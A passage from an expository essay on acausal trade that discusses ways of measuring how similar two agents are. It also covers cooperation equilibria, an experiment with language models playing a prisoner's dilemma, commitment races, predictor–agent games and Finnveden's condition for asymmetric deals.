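With γ = 0.5, *S* is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and the score is 0 + 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or about 0.78. Programs with equal outputs always score between 0 and 1, so 0.78 puts A and B towards the dissimilar end. But B is a mirror image of A, and niplav counts the high score as a fault because two such programs should come out as highly correlated. The score also depends heavily on γ, which the user has to choose. A and B score 0.20 if γ is 0.1 and 0.97 if γ is 0.9.

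If the outputs differ in even one position, the score is at least 1, so every program that gives your answer counts as closer to you than any program that doesn't. niplav is uneasy that the formula places a program far from you if it runs your code and then flips every bit of the result, even though that program depends on you completely. In a trade, it would be a contrary partner with *d* = −1, which a distance cannot express because it is never negative. One commenter made the related point that ordinary measures of correlation can be positive, negative or neutral.

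A trader would run into another problem first, because the formula requires running both programs to the end, and niplav would prefer a measure that avoids this. The trader would also learn the partner's choice by running its program, and this reduces *d* to zero.

niplav's second formula looks at influence instead of raw memory. For each snapshot, it calculates how much each cell contributes to one chosen bit of the output, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among the players. The cells are the players here, and a cell takes part by flipping its bit. The formula then compares the two programs' lists of contributions, after rearranging one memory to fit the other as well as possible. Mirror images now match, but niplav thinks the rearranging is too permissive, since it can make quite different programs look alike. The formula also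 rates two programs as dissimilar if one computes the left half of the output first and the other computes the right half first. niplav describes the whole effort as premature formalization.

### Similarity as shared information

niplav also considered a measure based on information, and suspected that it might turn out to be the right one. Meulemans and colleagues take this approach. They call two agents functionally similar if their policies contain information about each other. This can happen because the agents have a common origin, as copies of one AI model or organisms with shared genes do. It can also happen because they independently found similar solutions to a similar task.

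Shannon's mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one thing by learning another. Suppose you and your partner are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, and you make the same choice 90 per cent of the time. Learning your own choice gives you about 0.53 bits about your partner's, out of a possible 1. In the dilemma, the break-even *d* of 1/3 corresponds to matching two times in three, which is only 0.08 bits, so a trade may need very little shared information. But you would be foolish to cooperate with a partner that makes the opposite choice 90 per cent of the time, even though it also shares 0.53 bits with you.

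The algorithmic information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it applies to single objects and needs no probabilities. Two programs share algorithmic information if you can describe them together more briefly than separately. If each takes 1,000 bits to describe alone and the pair takes 1,400, they share 600. A program and its copy share nearly everything, because describing the copy takes only a few extra bits.

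Meulemans and colleagues combine this idea with a Solomonoff prior, which gives higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe that contains you and an agent similar to you has a shorter description than one with you and an equally complicated but unrelated agent. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always has positive mutual information with its environment, which may contain other agents. A reasoner that starts from this prior therefore treats its own choices as some evidence about the rest of the world, without any special assumption about copies.

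Knowing only that the shared information is positive doesn't guarantee a trader much. The amount may be far below 0.08 bits, or the information may concern something other than the partner's choice in this game.

No program can calculate algorithmic information in general either. Suppose one could find the length of the shortest description of any text. You could then write a second program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first one that takes more than a million bits to describe. The second program consists of the first program, a loop and the number one million, so it is probably much shorter than a million bits. If the first program is too long for that, you can choose a larger number. But the second program prints a text that no program so short can print, so the first program cannot exist.

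The limit that ruled out a universal predictor also prevents exact measurement of how similar two programs are. We can approximate their similarity, because any file compressor gives an upper bound on the length of a program's shortest description. But the information two programs share is the sum of their separate description lengths minus the length of their joint description. If all three lengths are overestimates, the result may be too high or too low, and we cannot tell which. For example, two programs with a deep resemblance will look unrelated if the compressor misses it.

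### Equilibria that depend on beliefs about similarity

Agents in this framework predict their own actions as well as everything else, so they treat an action as evidence about whatever resembles them. They choose as evidential decision theory recommends. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents' behaviour is optimal and stable given how similar they really are. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and about its correlation with the others. They prove that such agents come to play close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth. They construct such priors using reflective oracles, which no ordinary program can compute.

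The two kinds of equilibrium can differ. Suppose two exact copies each believe that *d* between them is 0.1. Both defect, which is the best policy given that belief. Since neither ever cooperates, neither sees what would happen if it did, and nothing contradicts the belief. If they knew the true value of *d*, both would cooperate.

### Cooperating on the strength of one number

Even without a general measure, somebody might supply a rough estimate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) imagine two people who each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before moving, each policy receives a single number indicating how different the two policies are. A mediator could provide this number, or the policies could detect that they came from the same code base. The people choose their policies by ordinary causal reasoning, so this approach avoids the dispute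 over the reasons premise.

In the main example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives the defector 1, which is the familiar prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff. Each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if its measured difference from the other policy is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4 the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

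If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate, and neither person gains by changing hers:

1. Suppose you lower your threshold by a small amount *x*. The gap is now *x*.
2. You cooperate if *x* plus your random amount is at most 1 − *x*, so your chance of cooperating falls by 2*x*.
3. Your partner cooperates if *x* plus its random amount is at most 1, so its chance falls by *x*.
4. You gain 1 × 2*x* from defecting more and lose 3 × *x* from your partner's defecting more, so you are worse off by *x*.

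When you cooperate less, your partner's cooperation falls half as fast as yours, which has the same effect as a *d* of 1/2. Cooperation in the dilemma requires a *d* of only 1/3. Unfortunately, the same calculation holds if both thresholds are 0.1, so two people can also get stuck at policies that cooperate a tenth of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable difference signal can support every outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent. Programs that read each other's code can reach the same set of outcomes, but here the programs need only a signal that is always 0 or 1. The construction assigns each player a policy. If both submit their assigned policies, the signal is 0 and the policies play their parts in the chosen outcome. Otherwise the signal is 1, and each assigned policy holds the other player to what she could secure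 against a hostile opponent.

This signal only checks for two particular policies, which need not be alike, and it can support very lopsided deals. For example, if cooperating were worth 2 to the other player, one player could always cooperate while the other did so only two-thirds of the time. A second theorem covers signals that behave more like measures of difference. One of its conditions is that no policy may look more similar to yours than a copy of yours does. Under the theorem's conditions, in games like the dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

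They also tested whether neural networks would find such equilibria. In their more complicated version of the dilemma, a move is a mathematical function, and the payoff depends on how close it is to a cooperative function or a selfish one. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives −5. The two networks saw a noisy measure of how much they differed and took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

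Oesterheld and colleagues then pretrained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small. They lost part of this cooperation when they went on to train against each other, but 26 of 28 pairs kept some, and the average payoff was −2.77.

Pretraining was necessary because cooperating with similar partners is worthwhile only if they also cooperate based on similarity. Otherwise, the best reply is to defect. Separated traders have the same difficulty but no shared training phase to solve it, so both must already be disposed to act on similarity. The experiment also relied on a signal that someone else guaranteed.

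### Similarity scores for language models

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried to obtain such a signal for real systems. They first told nine language models, as a percentage, how similar each was to its partner, then had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where similarity above 50 per cent justifies cooperating. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in seven games out of ten, and never at 100 per cent.

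They then calculated scores from the models' behaviour. One method was to count how often two models gave the same answers on a test, and another was to have each model read the other's answers and reasoning and rate the similarity. Most scores fell between 62 and 99 per cent. The exception was the rate of agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that current models often get wrong. The models mostly cooperated when the score came from questions about morality or personality, but defected almost every time when it came from agreement on the exam.

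Agreement on an exam tells you little about how a model will play the dilemma, but few models considered where a similarity score came from. Of the five that Kundu and colleagues tested on this, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that a score based on random coin tosses or die rolls is meaningless. Even so, when that score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek cooperated in about 25 per cent of games and Gemma in about 67 per cent, although such a score gives no estimate of *d*.

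### How learning about a partner can lower *d*

Learning how your partner reasons may raise or lower *d*, depending on how much its reasoning resembles yours. The postal worker's nearly flawless forecast reduced *d* to about zero, but even a less accurate forecast of what your partner will *do* can lower *d* enough to end the trade.

Suppose you and your partner are each equally likely to cooperate, and you make the same choice 80 per cent of the time, so *d* is 0.6. You then see a forecast of your partner's move that is right 95 per cent of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with your own choice. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, your expectations become:

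| Forecast | Chance of cooperation if you cooperate | Chance if you defect | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| "Cooperate" | 98.7% | 82.6% | 0.16 |
| "Defect" | 17.4% | 1.3% | 0.16 |

Either forecast lowers *d* below 1/3, so you should defect even when the forecast is favourable. Your choice is still evidence about your partner, but you already have most of that information from the forecast. In this example, defecting is the better choice if the forecast is right more than about 87 per cent of the time.

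This makes *d* awkward to estimate, because the most thorough way to find out whether a partner reasons like you is to follow its reasoning, and following it to the end reveals its decision. A trader would have to stop examining the partner's method before reaching its conclusion, or fix a policy before looking, as an updateless agent would.

### Whether agents like you share your values

A cooperation scheme such as Oesterheld's 2017 proposal needs partners who reason as you do but want different things. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni doubts that there are enough of them. He sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with others. He thinks this is a reason for humans and early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences too, not to base decisions on such cooperation.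 He has since written that his argument basically holds up, though he considers other topics more important.

Nguyen and Aldred argued that the best choice in a very large population depends on how *d*ₛ, the dependence between your choice and the choice of someone who shares your values, compares with *d*ₒ, the dependence between your choice and the choice of someone who doesn't. Suppose two equally large groups care about different causes, and each member can produce either 1 unit for her own cause or 3 for the other group's. Serving the other cause is then better only if 3*d*ₒ is greater than *d*ₛ.

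If *d*ₛ is 0.3 and *d*ₒ is 0.06, then 3*d*ₒ is 0.18, which is less than *d*ₛ, so sticking to your own cause is better. The benefit would have to be more than five times the cost to change this.

Jim Buhler gives a longer argument for a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, although he now disagrees with some of the argument and prefers DiGiovanni's version. He thinks a shared decision theory is far from enough to connect two agents' choices. They must also have met compatible evidence and process evidence in similar ways. A person might respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood or who tells her, so her choices today may not be connected even with those she would have made on another day.

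Buhler also compares agents with animals. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably have a common ancestor, because evolution seldom produces such close matches independently. Likewise, an agent whose decisions match yours probably has a similar origin, and therefore similar values. The exceptions might want almost anything, and Buhler thinks trying to help them is more likely to waste effort than to produce gains from trade. He recommends acting as you would have without considering distant agents, unless you find solid evidence against this.

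The argument about moods is less damaging than the one about origins. If small disturbances weaken your connection with everyone equally, the comparison between *d*ₛ and *d*ₒ doesn't change. Some reasoning, such as Hofstadter's division sum, also gives the same result in any mood. The argument about origins lowers only *d*ₒ, and it conflicts with Oesterheld's view that values and decision theories vary independently. Nobody has measured either dependence, and Buhler admits that his case relies on intuitions.

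### Disagreements that no observation settles

Two people may also disagree about *d* for the same pair of agents without either ever turning out to be wrong. If you defect, nobody can check what your partner would have done if you had cooperated, whereas anyone can check whether 8,633 is prime.

Suppose you think your partner will cooperate with probability 0.6 if you cooperate and 0.1 if you defect, so you put *d* at 0.5. A friend agrees with the second figure but thinks the first should be 0.2, so she puts *d* at 0.1. Cooperating is better on your estimate, and defecting is better on hers. If you defect, your partner's choice is evidence only about the second figure, which you and your friend already agree on. Cooperating gives you evidence about the first figure, but a single observation is not much evidence.

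This can block a trade that both parties want. One party considers committing to cooperate but decides against it because it judges that the other would not reciprocate. The other believes it would have reciprocated. Because the commitment never happens, neither estimate is tested, and both parties could repeat the mistake in later trades even as their knowledge of ordinary mathematics improves.

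One reason for optimism is that people estimate these correlations with the same habits of thought they use to predict answers they can check, and checking exposes bad habits. If capable reasoners end up with similar habits, they may also agree about what would follow from choices nobody makes. They will certainly agree in clear cases, such as two calculators running the same program. But two sets of habits can predict checkable answers equally well and still lead to different estimates elsewhere, especially about partners who resemble you only loosely.

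Agents in contact can test their estimates of the correlation by occasionally cooperating at random and observing the result, though this risks upsetting an arrangement that already works. They can also pool their habits of thought and give more weight to the habits that have done better on checkable questions. Traders in separate universes can't observe the result of an experiment or compare records, so each must hope that the other's estimate is close to its own.

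### How much error the dilemma can bear

In the dilemma, *c*/*b* is 1/3, and cooperating has an expected advantage over defecting of 3*d* − 1.

| Estimate of *d* | Expected advantage of cooperating | How far the true value can fall short before cooperating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | estimate already too low |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | estimate already too low |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
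| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

An estimate of 0.4 is too inaccurate if the true correlation is a sixth lower, but an estimate of 0.9 could be more than twice the true value and still lead to the right decision. Near-copies can therefore trade using a rough estimate, while partners that are only moderately similar need a more accurate one than anyone can currently produce.

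The advantage of cooperating rises linearly with *d*, so only your average estimate matters, and uncertainty about *d* is not itself a reason to defect. If you think *d* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the best choice is the same as if it were 0.4. Systematic bias in the estimate is worse, and the choice of method can easily introduce it.

The choice between cooperating and defecting can depend on how a similarity score is interpreted. The language models that used the scores in Kundu and colleagues' experiment often treated them as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. Most then assumed that the partner would defect in the remaining cases, which makes *d* equal to the score. A few assumed that it would make the opposite choice, which makes *d* twice the score minus 1. At a score of 0.6, *d* is 0.6 under the first assumption, which favors cooperating, and 0.2 under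 the second, which favors defecting. The two assumptions lead to opposite choices for every score between 1/3 and 2/3.

A higher ratio of benefit to cost leaves more room for error. If the benefit is ten times the cost, *d* only has to exceed 0.1, so an estimate of 0.4 can be too high by almost 0.3. But if *d* is negative, you lose on average at any ratio. If your true *d* with a loosely similar stranger is −0.05 and you estimate it at 0.05, you will expect to gain from any trade whose benefit is more than twenty times its cost, and on average you will lose more the larger the benefit is.

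## Comparing the computing power of the two parties

Two agents that must each simulate the other to the end never finish, but the regress disappears if only one of them simulates. Suppose the stronger party can compute a billion steps and the weaker party a thousand. If the weaker party chooses without simulating the stronger one, the stronger party can simulate it, see its move, and still have almost all its steps left.

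Suppose the stronger party's rule in the dilemma is to copy the move it foresees. The weaker party then gets 2 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't, so its *d* is 1. But it has to know that the stronger party follows this rule, and it can't check by running the stronger party. The stronger party already knows the weaker one's move when it chooses, so its *d* is 0, like that of the player who heard the postal worker's forecast. If the weaker party pays, the stronger one would get 3 instead of 2 by breaking its rule.

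### An agent that can run its predictor

Drescher described "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and computing power but cannot simulate the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor step by step.

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
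2. The forecast is now certain, and it stays certain whichever choice the agent imagines making.
3. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking B alone under either forecast, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without knowing what the agent's simulation will show. It forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves B empty.

The agent can run the predictor, and it gets $1,000. If it had been too weak to do so, it would have treated the forecast as depending on its choice, taken B alone and found $1 million. The predictor needs very little computing power to predict this agent. The time hierarchy theorem rules out a general method that is always faster than the agents it predicts, but a four-step argument can establish what a particular agent will do.

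An updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy before it learns anything, but it fails here because updateless decision theory in its usual form sets aside what the agent observes while still using whatever it can calculate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing a policy is never worse than reacting to observations, because one available policy is to react to them. That argument doesn't cover the forecast, which Drescher's agent calculated for itself.

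A version with proof searches shows that computing power is only part of the problem. One party searches for proofs of any length in Peano arithmetic. The other searches only for proofs up to a certain length, but in standard set theory, which can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true.

| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory, limited search | Arithmetic, unlimited search | B alone | $1,000,000 |
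| Arithmetic, unlimited search | Set theory, limited search | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can't run the predictor, but its axioms imply that the predictor's proofs are reliable. It can therefore prove that the predictor fills B exactly when the agent takes B alone, so it takes B alone.

In the second row, the agent can run the predictor and see its verdict. If B is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If B is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of a higher payoff. It takes both boxes in either case, and there is a short proof of this in set theory, so the predictor leaves B empty.

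You could defend the agent in the second row. It can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so, unlike the agent in the first row, it has no proof that the forecast tracks its choice. An agent that can run its predictor could also do well by not running it, or by running it and ignoring the result, provided the predictor can tell that it will do so.

However, ignoring the result is sometimes unwise. Suppose your partner's program is the single instruction "defect", with a comment saying that it defects only because it predicted you would. Its move doesn't depend on yours, so you would lose 1 by cooperating. A strong agent therefore has to work out whether the weak party reached its verdict by reasoning about the agent, without letting the verdict itself determine the agent's move.

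In the dilemma, the weaker party can reason as the predictor did. It knows that a stronger party that computes the weaker party's move and then picks the best reply will defect. So the weaker party defects too, and both get 0 when they could have had 2.

### A game that rewards ignorance

Slepnev's game makes the disadvantage of being a good predictor more vivid. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

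*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a human playing this game against a powerful agent that follows updateless decision theory. The human doesn't quite know how the theory works but has heard that the agent predicts very well. He concludes that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so he writes 9 and gets $9. The agent writes 1 and gets $1, because any higher number would have left it with nothing. The post compares the human's inability to predict the agent to the advantage of moving first, and calls it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

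The human gains from his ignorance only because the agent can foresee that he will name 9. If it couldn't and named 5, both would get nothing. Being simple and easy to predict also helps only in some games. In Slepnev's game and in Chicken, the best reply to an aggressive move is to give way. But in the dilemma, the best reply to every move is to defect, so a simple player who always pays gets −1 against a stronger player who reasons causally.

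The agent would also do better if it were known to refuse unfair demands some of the time. Suppose it answers 5 with 5. When it foresees a higher number *m*, it accepts with probability *q* and otherwise names 5, and both get nothing. The human expects *mq* dollars from naming *m* and $5 from naming 5, so naming *m* earns more on average only if *q* is greater than 5/*m*.

| Human's number | The demand pays if the agent gives way more often than |
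|---|---|
| 6 | 83% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 8 | 63% |
| 9 | 56% |

An agent that gives way slightly less often than this makes every such demand unprofitable and still collects something from people who make one anyway. But the rule deters only people whose demands depend on it. A human who knows only that the agent predicts well will write 9 whatever its rule is, so refusing him costs the agent $1 and gains it nothing. His belief that powerful predictors give way is itself a crude prediction of the agent's behavior, though, and fewer people would hold it if such agents usually refused.

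### Whether there is a race to commit first

The human who names 9 has in effect committed himself before the agent could. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 forum post, argues that agents have a general incentive to commit first, which could end badly for everyone. By consequentialists, the post means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to any credible threat, so in a game of Chicken between them, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

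"First" here refers to the order in which agents think and commit, not to clock time, so the argument applies even to parties in separate universes. As each agent thinks, it learns about others in some order and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that commits before thinking about you is first from your point of view, whenever it lived. Choosing an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent with limited time has to decide how much to think before choosing one. Further thought improves the choice but may also reveal a commitment that the agent will then give way to.

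The danger is that two agents make conflicting commitments without knowing of each other. In the post's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

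Suppose there are 10 units to divide and the second party can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives each party 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party twice as much as the second, about 6.7 to 3.3. If each party insists on the rule that favors it, their demands add up to 11.7, and each regards the other as a bully.

The post considers the objection that clever agents would foresee this. It argues that they would weigh the risk against the gain from committing early, but that the gain would still push them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. The post leaves open how big the problem is.

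In April 2025, a reply on the same forum argued that there is no such time pressure, because an agent has only two deadlines and neither is close. The agent must commit before it simulates the other party in enough detail to read that party's commitments, and before it has used so much computing power on its decision that the other party can no longer simulate it. On this view, an agent can think for a long time about what to demand, provided it doesn't look at the other party.

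The reply also proposes commitments that limit the loss when they conflict. For example, two parties divide a pie, and each has committed to taking 51 per cent without seeing the other's commitment. Each destroys any of the other's share above 49 per cent, plus half a point more for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. By the same rule, two claims of 55 per cent would leave each party with 35. Small disagreements therefore destroy little of the pie, while large ones destroy enough to discourage greedy claims.

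The reply also answers the human who names 9 by comparing agents like him to rocks with ultimatums carved on them. An ordinary rock has no power to trade. If an intelligent being turned itself into a rock to win a bargain, the real opponent is the being that made that decision, and a policy of refusing its rocks may deter it.

Four days after posting, the reply's writer reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rock that became one before learning of the exception. This improves the agent's results against those rocks and doesn't seem to create more of them, because by definition they didn't consider the exception when they decided to become rocks. But if many agents reason this way, becoming a rock becomes advantageous again. The writer concluded that commitment races might remain a serious problem.

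The reply is right that nobody has to hurry in the ordinary sense, but the 2019 post had already excluded clock time from its argument. The remaining dispute is whether an agent can think carefully about what to demand without working out what others will demand. The agent can avoid simulating others in detail, but it would find it harder to reason about fair division in general without concluding anything about how others reason about it. A strong agent may also find a weak party's commitment obvious with very little thought.

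Refusing threats can also work after a stronger party has modelled you, although causal decision theorists don't see how it could. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who can predict an artificial agent perfectly from its source code. He has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus was out, so he releases it. He would not release it against an agent that would refuse to pay.

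Now suppose the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, but the agent can still rewrite itself before he decides. A causal agent sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because that won't change the researcher's copy. On one way of modelling the case, it would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from rewriting it this way. An agent that considers what its code does wherever it runs will rewrite itself to refuse, since the researcher's copy would do the same. Traders in separate universes are also in this position, because neither can alter the model that the other has of it.

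### Paying to simulate the other side

The discussion so far has assumed that the stronger party can simulate the weaker one for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's move. In its main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the system is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses the $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines because Bobble would cheat if she trusted it.

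Suppose that for $7,000 Alice can have a programmer run the system in a sandbox. There is then an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble. The results at other prices follow in the same way:

| Cost of checking | Bobble cheats | Alice checks | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2% | 5 times in 6 | $22,500 | $25,000 |
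| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Usually | Never | 0 | 0 |

When checking takes less computation, Bobble cheats less often, but Alice doesn't check more often. She checks just often enough that Bobble gains nothing by cheating, and that rate depends on Bobble's payoffs. As long as checking takes some computation, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to cheat and doesn't trade.

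Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes few resources makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player. This means that the simulated player could make both sides better off than in any ordinary equilibrium by openly committing to a move. The dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because a causal reasoner would still defect if their partner openly committed to paying. Giving one side the power to simulate therefore doesn't help. Alice can benefit from checking because she has no opportunity to cheat Bobble.

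Free simulation can even harm the party that has it. In this game, the simulator picks a row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always prefers left, so the simulator picks down and gets 2. With simulation, the other player can pick right, counting on the simulator to see this and answer with up. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. As in Slepnev's game, the party with more computing power does worse because it gives way to a move it can foresee.

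Simulation can harm both sides when the weaker one needs privacy. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each, but one of them must then protect her savings with a four-letter password. If her partner can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She expects this, so she turns the business down.

The results for Alice and Bobble assume that the simulation reveals the system's exact move. In a simple trust game, simulating Bob's robot doesn't help if the robot can randomize unpredictably, but Kovařík and colleagues found that it can help if Alice can also trust the robot partially. In their example, partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot is honest and limits Alice's loss to $25,000 if it steals. If the robot is honest less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice prefers partial trust. Bob earns less from partial trust than from full trust,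 so he has a reason to keep the robot's honesty above that level.

None of this transfers easily to acausal trade. The 2023 model assumes perfectly reliable simulation, and the simulator must have the other side's actual code. Even in ordinary dealings, the other side could supply fake code. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality. Inferring the code of a party in another universe may take more resources than a single trade is worth.

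### What the weaker party can find out

The weaker party in an acausal trade can't do what Alice did, because it lacks both the stronger party's code and the power to run it. It could still learn something by reasoning about how the stronger party was trained. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, plays far better than any human, but its training procedure is simple compared with the network it produced. Someone who understands that procedure can be confident that AlphaZero would never accept a bribe to lose a game, even if they can't predict its moves.

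To be confident that the stronger party will reciprocate, the weaker party needs to know how the stronger one came about and what it ended up wanting. Across universes, it can only guess at both. A much stronger party can also work out which signs of good faith the weaker one would look for. If it wants the weaker party's cooperation but doesn't intend to reciprocate, it has every reason to show those signs, and the weaker party will never find out whether it reciprocated.

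In the dilemma, the weaker party should pay if it thinks that more than a third of stronger parties pay exactly when they foresee its payment, even if the rest never pay.

But the weaker party's uncertainty also affects the stronger party's incentives. If a weaker party can't distinguish a stronger party that pays from one that doesn't, its decision depends on its opinion of stronger parties in general, so one stronger party's choice to pay has little connection with whether the weaker one pays. Suppose the weaker party puts its *d* at 0.9 and the stronger party puts its own at 0.1. With the dilemma's payoffs, the weaker party expects to gain 1.7 by paying, and the stronger party expects to lose 0.7. The stronger party therefore won't pay, and the weaker party's estimate was wrong.

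### Finnveden's condition for a deal

The terms of a trade don't have to be equal, and unequal terms may suit a stronger party that sees little connection between the two choices. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when two parties can find terms that both would accept. Each party's perceived influence over the other is how much more likely it thinks the other is to follow the deal if it follows the deal itself. This is the party's own estimate of *d*.

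Let *d*₁ be the weaker party's influence and *d*₂ the stronger party's. The weaker party gives up *c*₁ to provide the stronger party with a benefit of *b*₁, and the stronger party gives up *c*₂ to provide the weaker party with a benefit of *b*₂. Suppose the stronger party can scale its contribution by any positive factor *k*, giving up *kc*₂ to provide a benefit of *kb*₂.

1. The weaker party gains from following the deal if *d*₁ × *k* × *b*₂ is greater than *c*₁.
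2. The stronger party gains if *d*₂ × *b*₁ is greater than *k* × *c*₂.
3. If both hold, you can multiply the two inequalities together. The factor *k* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

 *d*₁ × *d*₂ × (*b*₁/*c*₁) × (*b*₂/*c*₂) > 1.

4. Conversely, suppose this product is greater than 1. Choose the *k* that makes the ratio of expected benefit to cost the same for both parties. The two ratios multiply to the product in step 3, so each is its square root, which is also greater than 1. Both parties then gain.

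A deal therefore exists exactly when the two perceived influences and the two benefit-to-cost ratios have a product greater than 1. With influences of 0.9 and 0.1 and ratios of 3 each way, the product is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.81, and there is no deal. With ratios of 4, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 × 4 = 1.44, and there is one. If the weaker party pays 1, the limits on the stronger party's payment are:

| Ratio each way | Product | Least the weaker party will accept | Most the stronger party will pay |
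|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

At ratios of 4, a payment of about 0.30 gives both parties the same expected gain, roughly 0.10. If both follow the deal, the weaker party receives about 1.22 for its payment of 1, while the stronger party receives 4 for 0.30. The stronger party gets much better terms because it sees so little connection between its own choice and the weaker party's that it needs a large return to make paying worthwhile.

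Unequal influence also makes deals harder to find. Two parties with influences of 0.5 each need ratios of just over 2, but parties with influences of 0.9 and 0.1 need ratios of more than 3.3, although the average influence is the same.

In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can only transfer money at face value. Each has an influence of 0.5, so the product of their influences and the dollars each can give per dollar spent is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If Bob transfers $2.33, each expects to gain about $0.17.

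In another example, Alice wants paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples, and either item costs him $6 to make. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far too low for a deal. Now suppose the universe contains many agents like Alice and many like Bob, and each has an influence of 0.2 over agents who share its values. In a large population, influence over the other group matters only relative to influence over one's own, so Finnveden divides the first by the second. The product becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, which makes a deal possible. The number of agents on each side doesn't matter, because the terms of the deal can compensate for any difference.

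The condition assumes that at least one side can adjust its help smoothly. If both parties in the example with ratios of 4 could only give 1 or nothing, the stronger one would refuse, unless it could give 1 with a probability of about 0.3. The condition also assumes that each party either follows the deal or does nothing, and that they settle on the same terms among those that would benefit both. Slepnev's game shows how much a party might gain by insisting on other terms.

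Finnveden also describes a case with a third party where other options matter besides following the deal or doing nothing. Two people can each give up $1 to give the other $3, but each payment also takes $1 from a third person. If both pay, they gain $2 each and the third person loses $2. The third person can pay $1 to give each of the others $1. If all three cooperate, the total gain is $3, so compensating the third person in full would leave the first two with only $1.50 each. They would rather leave him out, since they would then gain $2 each. He would rather that nobody cooperated.

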